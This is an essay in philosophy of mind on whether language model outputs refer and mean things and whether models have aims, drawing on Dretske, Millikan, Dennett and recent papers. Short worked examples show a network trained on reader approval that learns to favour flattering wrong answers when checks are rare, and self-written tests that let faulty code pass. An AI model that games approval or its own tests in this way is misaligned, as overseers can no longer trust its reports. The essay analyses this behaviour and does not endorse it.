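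Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that being trained only on text does not prevent a language model's words from referring to things, because the text has a history that connects it to those things. On their view, whether the words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and they do not claim to have settled that. They end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he learns to use it well and writes about Peano, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The case is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is a human being who has wants of his own and asks in one message to be let out.

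### Whether the words need an intention behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a word has meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models do not have them. In their main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally thinks she means that. Yet what she said seems to be false. Her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, although her listeners had a better interpretation available. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could mean any number of things in some possible language.

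A speaker's history with a word is not enough for them either. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the person it already refers to. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had expected this objection and replied that any such intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference, and that nobody should hold a machine to a higher standard.

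Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal by "bat" because the animal concept led her to speak. They think a language model has nothing comparable. It first breaks text into fragments that often do not match whole words. The letters of "bat" get the same code whichever bat the writer meant, and training rewards the model only for predicting the next fragment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they see nothing in it that marks its numbers as language. They say people find the output meaningful because they treat it as if a competent speaker had produced it. This pretence is often useful. If someone asks which mammals can fly and the model's answer includes "bat", the reader takes the word to mean the animal and may learn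 something.

The best answer to this argument accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions but questions what they say about the machine. The code for "bat" is the same in every sentence only when the word enters the network. Later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so the model's internal state differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket, and that state can affect what the model writes next. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a simpler case, a network called Othello-GPT that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when researchers altered this representation. The representation looks much like the implicit beliefs that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, which are inner states that correspond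 to parts of some system and guide behaviour.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state might represent many other things with the same structure as the board. But the history of the words can rule those out. If people's use of "bat" has already connected one sense with the animal and another with the equipment, the model's internal state only has to select one of them. So they have not shown, from the way text enters the network, that everything it produces is meaningless. The model may still not intend anything, since an intention may require goals or consciousness.

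They use another thought experiment to challenge the idea that a model inherits meaning much as a photocopy does. If people spoke a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings, a model trained on their texts would apparently end up with exactly the same numbers inside it as one trained on English. Someone who accepts the Twin Earth example can agree and add that the two models' words would refer to different things, as "water" does on the two planets.

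If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the words "potassium carbonate" in a language model's output refer to potassium carbonate, and statements containing them can be false. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A statement can be false even if whatever displays it isn't seeking the truth, as with a road sign that gives the wrong distance to Oxford.

### What a system can correct

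The octopus had only the cable, but language models now more often work inside systems with tools, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later Brains Blog post about their paper. Access to tools matters more for seeking the truth than for reference. In a single-author preprint dated August 2026, Reynolds assumes for the sake of argument that a model's states have content and asks whether the system could discover that it had got something wrong. The system here includes the language model and any records, sensors, tools and human reviewers that can affect the answer to a particular question.

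A laboratory may write "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" after running a calibrated assay, a procedure for measuring how much of a substance is present. Its logs, reference standards and later checks can then expose a mistake. A language model working from text alone may produce the same sentence because similar figures are common in laboratory reports. The two sentences mean the same thing and both may be true, but the amount of lead in the sample can affect only the laboratory's figure.

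Reynolds calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. Some answerability is inherited from training. Chemists, editors and instrument makers corrected many of the texts a model trained on, and the effects of their corrections may survive in its answers. The model inherits answerability from these corrections only if people made them by checking the facts. A model trained on propaganda may instead inherit what writers learned about pleasing an audience. Answerability is live if a new mismatch can still affect what the arrangement does. Inherited answerability cannot respond to anything that happens after training ends. For example, a model that learned arithmetic with a reliable automatic checker may be very good at it, but the checker is no longer there to catch new mistakes.

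Corrective control requires more than live answerability, because the arrangement must be able to detect and repair a new error. Reynolds gives five features that corrective control requires, and the lead assay can illustrate them.

1. Target access: the amount of lead in the sample affects what reaches the arrangement.
2. Detectability: the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard, such as a reference sample whose lead content is known.
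3. Independence of the check: the check does not merely repeat the original error. Running a badly calibrated instrument twice may give the same wrong figure twice.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing. A reference sample that always reads 10% too high is more helpful than a light that comes on when something is wrong.
5. Effective uptake: the mismatch can lead to a better figure in time to be of use. If the laboratory ignores every correct warning, it lacks this feature.

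The features come in degrees, and they must all belong to one connected path from the error to the repair. Writing code can provide such a path, as when a language model writes a function, runs it, and revises it after a test fails. A model that writes the function in one go and never runs it has no such path, even if the function works. Running tests does not guarantee control, because if the model misinterpreted the task and wrote the tests itself, a faulty function may pass them all.

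Most people reach opposite verdicts about reference for Izzy and the octopus. But as Reynolds points out, neither can correct an error that never shows up in the messages.

The two lead reports are enough to show the distinction between grounding and corrective control, without an experiment. Reynolds also makes predictions that need testing. Giving a medical system access to records should mainly help with questions that guidelines can answer, while giving it a measuring instrument should mainly help with questions about the patient's present condition. The preprint proposes such trials but reports none on real systems. Its simulations only check whether the planned analysis could detect differences deliberately put into artificial data. Even a positive trial result would only weakly support the five features, because a simpler theory, based only on what information each system receives,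 predicts the same pattern. Reynolds acknowledges this and says the fuller account must do better than the simpler one on new combinations of tools and tasks.

### With and without the tube

Suppose a chemist tells a language model that the tube on her bench holds one of the four salts and asks which it is. The model has no access to the tube. It may answer "sodium chloride", perhaps because people write about that salt most. If the tube holds potassium carbonate, the answer is false, but the tube's contents can't affect it. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer wouldn't help, since the model would still have no information from the tube.

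If she adds that the flame was lilac and the powder fizzed, the model can identify the powder as potassium carbonate, drawing on the work of chemists who corrected one another about flames and acids. Her message also gives it a live but narrow connection to the tube. If she typed "lilac" when the flame was yellow, the model will probably repeat her mistake until she notices it.

Now suppose the model runs the salt machine, which has a flame sensor, acid and a piece of blue glass, and the first flame test gives a wrong answer because of a trace of sodium in a potassium salt. A second flame test has access to the tube but is likely to repeat the error. Reynolds proposes measuring how often a check repeats a wrong first answer. If the first flame test is wrong on ten such samples, a second might be wrong on all ten and the blue glass test on only one. The blue glass would then be the better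 check on these samples, even if the two tests were equally accurate overall.

Control of this kind is always limited to particular errors. The machine may be able to correct a mistake about whether the powder contains sodium or potassium, but have no test that distinguishes baking soda from sodium carbonate. Adding such a test would extend its control without changing what its words refer to.

Corrective control lets evidence overturn a machine's answer, but it does not require the machine to choose its tests. A fixed routine of flame, blue glass and acid, with a rule for changing the answer, could have all five features for the four salts. Corrective control also does not show what the machine's target is, because someone has to specify the target before asking whether the machine can correct its errors. Reynolds notes that a system can get better at winning human raters' approval while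 its statements get less accurate. A salt machine that revised its answer whenever the chemist frowned could have the same five features, with her approval as the target.

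## The view that aims come from a history of selection or learning

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the noise made no difference. Nobody had to decide what hearts were for. Under Reynolds's account of correction, someone else has to specify whether the salt machine's target is the powder in the tube or the chemist's approval. If a history like the heart's could also determine what a state is about, it might settle that question.

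The American philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske built theories of content on this idea in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such theories try to account for original intentionality, so they cannot rely on functions that come from somebody's intentions. A trackpad's function is to move a cursor because its designers intended it to, but an intention is already about something. Natural selection provides functions without intentions, and an organ can have such a function even when it fails to perform it. For example, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

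### How a history makes room for error

Dretske began with indication, as when smoke indicates fire. Roughly, a state indicates F if it reliably occurs only when F is present. Indication by itself cannot be wrong. If a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ringing does not falsely indicate a visitor, because a doorbell with that fault no longer indicates visitors.

A frog catches flies by flicking its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and it will do the same to a lead pellet. The same brain state occurs both times. This is a problem for a theory of content on which a state stands for whatever it correlates with, because the frog's state would then stand for flies and pellets alike, and the frog could never be mistaken.

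Dretske's remedy was to ask why the state exists. A state has the function of indicating F if evolution selected it, or learning recruited it, because it indicated F. It then represents F, even when F is absent. Frogs have the state because it led their ancestors to flies. Pellets never fed a frog, so they don't help explain why frogs have the state, and a frog that snaps at one has made a mistake. The possibility of mistakes mattered to Dretske because he thought that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning when it gets them right (quoted in Egan, *How to Think about Mental Content*).

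Millikan put more weight on whatever uses the state. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes Millikan's example of the honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to nectar. The dance does this by matching its movements to the nectar's location, so it represents nectar as being there. For Millikan, a state can be about something even if it is usually wrong. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and most of the slaps may be false alarms. The slaps still mean danger, because beavers have the habit thanks to the occasions when the danger was real.

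### Fly, food or small dark thing

It is less clear what exactly the frog's state represents. There are at least three candidates, and what counts as a mistake depends on which one is right.

| If the state means | Snapping at a fly | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

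The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot distinguish between these candidates. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was an edible insect, so frogs that caught one also caught the other. Millikan favoured food, because the state helps a frog's stomach only if there is something to digest. Karen Neander favoured the small dark moving thing, because that is what a frog's visual system can pick out, and nothing in the system has broken down when a pellet goes by. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that none of these theories gives mental representations content as fine-grained as people usually assume they have.

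This matters for the theory, though perhaps not much for the frog, which has no use for the distinction between flies and beetles. On Neander's answer, the frog's response to the pellet is no longer an error. A frog's state could still be wrong on her view, for example if an injury produced it when nothing was there, but the theory would then need an example other than the one that made it attractive.

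In 1986 Dretske suggested that learning could narrow down what a state has the function of indicating. Suppose the salt machine has a state that at first occurs only after a lilac flame and fizzing. The machine then learns to enter the same state when a powder turns wet in damp air, and later learns a third sign. The state cannot have the function of indicating a lilac flame, since it now occurs without one. The signs all have potassium carbonate in common. A critic could say that the state instead indicates a long list of appearances, but that list changes whenever the machine learns a new sign.

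### Borrowed meanings and learned ones

According to Dretske, none of this applies to an ordinary computer. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), he argued that the meanings of a computer's symbols belong to its users. A pocket calculator displays 12 when someone presses the keys for 7 + 5, but what the symbols stand for has no effect on its circuits. He later compared this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break even if they meant something else or nothing.

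For Dretske, connecting the computer to a sensor would not be enough either. A car's fuel gauge responds to the fuel in the tank, but it has the job of indicating fuel only because engineers gave it that job. Unlike Harnad, who wanted to connect symbols with the world through the senses, Dretske also requires that a state has come to control what the system does partly because of what it indicates.

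Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something, without a designer assigning it that function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the argument with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and starts to peck whenever it is in that state. The state comes to cause pecking partly because it correlates with red pellets. It then has the function of indicating them, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

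Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin replies that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, though he admits this answer is incomplete. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but few people would say that thought controls the colour. That may be a good reason to deny that the plant acts, but it is a weaker reason to deny that any of its states has content. Millikan's theory allows evolution to give states content without learning.

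As Butlin notes with some surprise, Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine intelligence cannot be artificial because it has to come from learning. But engineers can build machines that learn, and had already done so by then. The engineers choose what to reward, but that need not make the machine's states derivative. Police handlers also choose what to reward when they train a dog to find drugs, and the dog's recognition of the smell is still its own, though the handler has clearly supplied its reason for looking.

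### Swampman and a random file

If content depends on history, a creature without a history has no thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and at the same moment happens to turn a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought it could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them. Most people find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which no objection did more than this one to keep them from accepting the theory.

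Some defenders accept the result. Butlin, for example, thinks such a creature would not be an agent at first. This is less arbitrary than it sounds if the theory describes what thoughts turn out to be, rather than how people recognise them. Someone who knew no chemistry would be just as sure, wrongly, that the liquid on Twin Earth was water.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, tries to keep the requirement of a history but shorten the history needed. A structure has content only if something it does helps explain why it is still there. If a state leads Swampman to his breakfast and he keeps it for that reason, the required history has begun. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, instead holds that his thoughts have meaning from the start, because they are still best understood as fitted to the world. A critic replies that history then plays no part in explaining meaning.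 The critic seems right, since what remains is a way of explaining present behaviour.

The case is less fanciful for machines. When an engineer copies a trained network to another computer, the copy inherits the original's history, much as a calf inherits its heart. But a random-number generator could in principle produce the same file by chance. The random network would name salts just as accurately as the trained one and behave identically in every test, so the chemist would have no reason to prefer either.

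This is a serious problem for the claim that history is necessary for seeking the truth, but less of a problem for the claim that history is good evidence. No one will ever encounter the random network, and knowing what training rewarded in an actual network is one of the few ways to form a reasonable expectation about how it will behave with a new sample.

### What training selects for

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that control how it turns inputs into outputs. Adjustments that lower its error or raise its reward tend to last. One can therefore ask what any state in the network did that led training to preserve it.

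Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of a language model's training, rewards only the prediction of text. Grindrod doubts that this can give the model's states the function of representing anything in the world. A model trained on a complex invented language whose words referred to nothing would still learn to continue the texts well, so success at the task does not seem to depend on a connection with the world.

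Even if training rewards a network only for predicting text, the network may develop states that indicate what the text is about, because these states could improve its predictions. In the same way, natural selection favours frogs only for leaving descendants, yet some states in a frog's brain represent flies, because catching flies was how frogs survived to breed. Othello-GPT's training, for example, appears to have kept the network's internal board because the position on a board determines which moves are legal. A model of an invented language would have no such subject matter to pick up, but this does not show that models of real languages ignore theirs. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) finds the evidence that language models represent the world quite strong, though it leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires.

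Pretraining does not favour truth over error. A model predicting an alchemist's notebook does better if it predicts what the alchemist wrote, including the mistakes. The model may have one state that indicates lead and another that indicates what alchemists believed about lead, and the text determines which one controls the next word.

After pretraining, engineers usually train the model further on human ratings. *What do Large Language Models Represent?* (Ruyant 2025) describes how people rate some of the model's answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The language model is then adjusted so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The states that survive are those that help produce answers people would probably approve of. If the raters check the facts, this training favours true answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it may be enough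 to give a model functions that involve the world. But it favours answers that merely seem right when the raters can't check them. Reynolds therefore predicts that such feedback will make a model more agreeable in conversation before it makes its answers more responsive to the facts.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor step made the difference between having content and lacking it, since models were already impressive before it. But how impressive a model is doesn't determine what its states are for. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, and most of their anatomy dates from when the birds flew, yet flippers are no longer for flight. According to theories that base function on recent selection, a short final stage of training could likewise change what a state is for. The step is also less minor than it was in 2024, because developers now put far more effort into training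 models by reward.

Much of that effort goes into tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however well it reads. This is the clearest case in which training keeps a state because it helps the network get something right. But the reward depends on the checker's result, which can differ from the truth. If the two never differed during training, nothing in the network's history makes one its target rather than the other, just as nothing in the pond separated flies from small dark things.

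### What the words are for

Grindrod thinks a model's words can have meaning even if its internal states do not. He draws on Millikan's account of language, according to which people keep copying words and grammatical forms because they are useful to both speaker and hearer. A statement, for example, has the function of giving the hearer a true belief. It has this function even when it fails to produce one and, on Millikan's view, even if the speaker intends nothing by it.

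A word in an output therefore has meaning if its usual function helps to explain why it appears there. This excludes the ant's track that happens to spell a sentence. Grindrod also excludes a program that just prints whichever word is most likely to follow the previous one, because its statistics are too shallow to reflect why people use a word. He thinks a large language model's statistics are deep enough. If so, when a model prints "The tube contains potassium carbonate", the sentence has the function of giving its reader a true belief about the tube. But the function belongs to the sentence, so the model need not be trying to inform anyone, just as a parrot need not be when its owner uses it to pass on true messages.

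Ruyant reaches a more sceptical conclusion by treating language models as models in the scientific sense, like a map or the equations for a pendulum. He argues that what a model represents depends on the norms its makers and users establish for using it, not on a history of selection. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to find her way around Brussels with it. On his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and its makers define what is appropriate when they filter out insults, choose trusted sources and collect ratings. He therefore treats a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of fiction, in which the user works out how a suitable conversation would go, so a false answer is not a malfunction.

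One of Ruyant's reasons is that some of the text fragments that models process, such as the "ired" in "undesired", do not stand for anything in the world. This is a weak reason, since the letters of a printed word do not stand for anything either. He also points out that developers train language models on texts, whereas they would train a model of the world on data about the world. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits less well when a checker rewards correct answers. A laboratory could also adopt the norm that a report is appropriate only if it names the salt that is actually in the tube. Ruyant could still say that the model represents appropriate reports, but in practice that would differ little from representing the salts.

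### From functions to goals

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, since something can have a function without pursuing anything, as a heart does. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it outputs a category for each image, and its weights are then adjusted towards the correct label. It ends up with states that make it output "panda", and it has those states because they correlate with pandas. By Dretske's standard, AlexNet acts as the bird does, yet it seems to have no goal.

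Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks a goal because its answers don't affect which inputs it gets next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions do affect its later inputs, and it learns from rewards without being told the right action. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward. Butlin holds that a system has a goal if its learning is sensitive to these later effects, so that it comes to do things because of what they lead to.

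One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the method moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a network receives a reward of 1 for naming the right salt and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The flame has come out lilac, so two potassium salts remain. Naming one of them now is worth 0.5 on average. Testing the powder in damp air earns no reward, but it lets the network name the salt for certain at the next step. If the estimate for the damp air test starts at 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimate rises, and over many trials it approaches 0.9. The network then chooses testing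 over guessing. The value also passes back to earlier steps. If acid is available to test the salts that give a yellow flame, lighting the burner comes to be worth about 0.73, compared with 0.25 for guessing at the start. A machine that calculated information gain only one step ahead would assign no value to lighting the burner, because that step alone gives no information about the salt.

A network that receives the flame colour and the acid result together and names the salt once is more like AlexNet. On Butlin's account, it has the function of naming salts but no goal. The network that orders its own tests does have a goal, and it keeps that goal even if its engineers stop training it, because its past learning still explains what it does. Another network that learned only to imitate this network's choices would have no goal, even if the two always behaved alike. This is a milder form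 of the difficulty raised by Swampman.

By the same reasoning, Butlin argued in 2022 that pretraining alone does not give a language model goals, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. His argument does not cover a model that engineers have also trained by rewarding whole sequences of actions with tools, and such a model seems to meet his conditions for having goals.

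The salt network's goal is still not quite the truth about the tube. After a yellow flame, if no acid is available, naming either sodium salt earns an average reward of 0.5, while reporting that both remain possible earns nothing, so the network will learn to guess. Engineers could correct this by giving a reward of, say, 0.6 for an honest report of two possibilities, but they would again be choosing what to reward.

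Now suppose that another network is rewarded when a reader approves of its report. The reader favors sodium chloride because she has heard of it. When she doesn't check a report, she approves of it 90% of the time if it names sodium chloride and 60% of the time if it names anything else. When she does check, she approves if and only if the name is right. For a tube of potassium carbonate, the network can name the salt correctly or say "sodium chloride". If she checks one report in ten, the correct name gets approval 64% of the time and the wrong one 81%. If she checks three in ten, the figures are 72% and 63%. The correct name does better only if she checks more than about 23% of the reports.

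Below that rate, training does not favor states that indicate the salt. Above it, such states survive because they help the network win approval, so the network may have states about the salts while its goal is to please the reader. If she stopped checking after training had ended, the network would go on naming the salts correctly, but if she stopped while training continued, it would learn to say "sodium chloride" every time.

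## Dennett's view that aims are patterns in behaviour

If a machine's aim depends on its history, someone who finds a trained network with no record of its training may be unable to tell what it aims at. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought she should treat the network as a rational agent and see how well that predicts its behaviour. If the predictions are good, and no simpler approach does as well, the network has the beliefs and aims she attributed to it. Dennett denied that there is any further question about whether it *really* has them.

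### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In 1971 Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a chess computer. From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's next move using the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This takes so much calculation that people mostly use this stance when something breaks. From the design stance, one assumes that the computer works as its designers intended. If its program looks three moves ahead and counts the pieces, one can predict its move by going through the same steps.

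Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer assumes that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. If only one move avoids checkmate, anyone who plays chess can predict that the computer will make it, without knowing anything about the program.

People can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett gave the example of a lectern. Someone might say that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone who knows that lecterns are heavy could already predict that. The same condition excludes the marble in a bowl, which caused trouble for the control view, because we can predict the marble's movement just as easily from the physical stance.

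The salt machine shows what the intentional stance can add. Suppose one machine always runs the flame test and then the acid test, while another calculates which test will be most informative. Someone hides the acid. A chemist who treats the second machine as trying to identify the salt will correctly expect it to use damp air after a lilac flame. Treating the first machine this way would mislead her, because it will still make the movements of adding acid even though the bottle is missing. She can predict the first machine better from the design stance. She could also predict the second from its program, but that would take more work, and she would learn nothing about a machine that makes the same choices using a different program.

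### Why the view does not allow just anything

People are free to adopt Dennett's stance towards a machine, but whether the predictions they make from it come true isn't up to them. His view can still sound as if a machine has aims whenever somebody finds it convenient to say so. Jonathan Bennett remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have attacked, often intemperately, Dennett's talk of a stance people can adopt or not.

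Dennett developed this answer in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing them item by item. Babbage's table has such a pattern because its formula can replace the list. A pattern can be real even if it has exceptions. If a printer got two entries in forty wrong, the formula and a note of the two misprints would still be shorter than the list.

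Dennett thought beliefs and aims were patterns that are there whether or not anyone looks for them. His main example of such a pattern came from the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. One group of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone could predict the grid square by square without ever mentioning gliders, but someone who notices the glider can work out almost at once where it will be after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way.

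His view therefore differs from the historical one about some machines. One example is the network that was rewarded with a reader's approval and still names salts correctly if she stops checking after training. On the historical account, its aim is still her approval. Dennett's test favours naming the salt correctly as its aim, because a network trying to please her would now print "sodium chloride". On his view, a file with the same weights would have the same aim even if it came from a random-number generator.

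### A coin detector in Panama

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett argued that nobody's thoughts have original intentionality. He began with the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which enters a state he called Q when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also put it into Q. People call this a mistake only because the detector's designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters, not slugs.

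Now suppose the detector goes to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, and standard drinks machines could not tell the two apart. In Panama, the detector is right when it accepts a balboa, and a US quarter is a kind of slug, although nothing inside the detector has changed. According to Dennett, the detector gets even its first balboa right if the Panamanian drinks company chose it for its ability to recognise balboas. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones would mean something once people had put it to use.

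Searle and Dretske could agree with all this, because they thought a coin detector had only derived intentionality. But Dennett said the same about people. Suppose someone moves a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. Jones sees one and thinks what he would normally think on seeing a horse. Dennett's opponents insist that Jones either wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse, even if nobody could find out which, but Dennett thought there might be no answer.

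Dennett gave another example of a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane, but when visitors show them acetylene, they call that glug too. Nothing the tribe has said or done settles whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that general kind, so Dennett concluded that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. He would presumably say the same of a salt machine that calls potassium bicarbonate "potassium carbonate", if nothing in its use or behaviour distinguished the two.

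### The robot and the sleeper

In Dennett's second thought experiment, someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to lie frozen in a capsule until 2401. She can't count on her descendants to look after it. If she builds a fixed shelter, someone may put a road through it, so she puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. Other sleepers may have robots too, so hers must judge when to compete with them and when to cooperate.

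Since the woman it protects will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It needs to monitor its internal states and can report on them. It may spend a century on a project that she would have thought foolish, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon her. Yet someone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that, because the robot exists to protect her, it merely behaves as if it were planning.

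Dennett then pointed out that, according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, people are survival machines too. Evolution built human bodies in ways that preserved genes, and people have since acquired interests that conflict with preserving them, just as the robot might. If the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Dennett concluded that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

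In this account, human meanings come from natural selection, which does not represent anything. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett compares this with Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Natural selection likewise produces well-designed organisms without a designer who knows how to make them.

### What Searle and Dretske answered

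Searle thought Dennett had abolished the distinction between having a mental state and merely behaving as if one had it. For Searle, a thirsty woman is thirsty whatever anyone finds it useful to say about her. He also argued that people cannot have got their meanings from natural selection, because it has no purposes, only effects that biologists describe in terms of purpose. Dennett, who had expected this objection, replied that meanings which come from other meanings must ultimately come from something that has none, or the series would never end.

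Dennett's argument relies on two senses of "derived". A list on paper derives its meaning from its readers, while human thoughts derive from natural selection, which doesn't interpret them. Human thoughts could therefore have original intentionality even if Dennett is right about their origin. But the robot's states could have it too, since nobody is awake to interpret them. The argument therefore seems to support holding people and robots to the same standard more strongly than it counts against original intentionality.

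Dretske wrote to Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it later, as the robot might by learning in its first years. Dennett, following Jerry Fodor, objected that this requires an arbitrary line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. He also saw no reason why learning should give a state its meaning if natural selection cannot. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and the behaviour plainly has a purpose. Dretske was willing to deny that there are innate beliefs. His answer still allows a machine that learns to have thoughts of its own, so of the two answers, only Searle's gives a reason to think the robot never could.

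### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block presented the best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour. A conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of sensible ways. Suppose programmers list all of them and store a table with a sensible reply for every point in each. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. We could use the intentional stance to predict this machine as accurately as we predict a person, but the machine works nothing out, because the programmers did the thinking when they chose the replies.

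No one could build such a table. If an interrogator had just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, the table would need 10⁸¹ entries for her twenty-seventh remark, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In practice, any machine that converses this well must produce its answers in a way that needs far less storage. Block could accept this, because he needed the machine to be possible only in principle. If it is, whether something is thinking depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

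For the four salts, however, the table would fit on a card. A machine that follows the card could order the same tests as one that calculates information gain, and print the same names. Dennett could say that nobody needs the intentional stance to predict the card machine, because reading the card is just as easy. But while the chemist uses only these four salts, she could also predict the calculating machine from the card. The machines differ when she adds a fifth salt and enters its properties, because the calculating machine can use them but the card has no line for them. On Dennett's view, we can therefore distinguish real lookup tables from machines that work things out, as long as we test them in enough new situations. We still cannot exclude Block's imaginary table, because it already has an entry for every situation.

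Requiring inner structure can also lead to mistakes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece lets another attack. The program need not represent discovered attacks, since its search through possible moves may produce each one separately. An opponent who expects them will still play better against it.

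Another difficulty is that prediction succeeds by degrees. A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a champion does, but she makes worse moves, so an observer who assumes she will play the best move predicts her badly. The observer can explain her moves better by attributing mistakes to her, such as not noticing the bishop. But with enough such mistakes, any move can be explained as rational. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. Researchers have since tried to measure where a system falls between them.

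### Putting a number on the stance

An early attempt, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, calculated the probability that a system is an "agent" and not merely a "device". As Xu and Rivera (2024) report in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they tested it only in small grid worlds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. For a single decision, it is

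MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, d is the option the system takes, and n is the number of options. p_β(d | s) is the probability that an imagined agent pursuing the goal would take option d in that situation. β sets how competent this agent is. At zero it chooses at random, and at higher values it chooses the best option more reliably. E is the average over what the system actually does. The formula uses the best-fitting β and measures how much better the imagined agent predicts the system than random choice does. For several decisions, one adds up the terms.

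In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent model does the same, and assigns the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and so does one that always moves away, because reliable avoidance counts as equally goal-directed.

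The same formula gives scores for machines that name one of four equally common salts.

| Machine | Goal: print the right name | Goal: print "sodium chloride" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.39 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly | 0.45 | 0 |
| Always prints "sodium chloride" | 0 | 1.39 |

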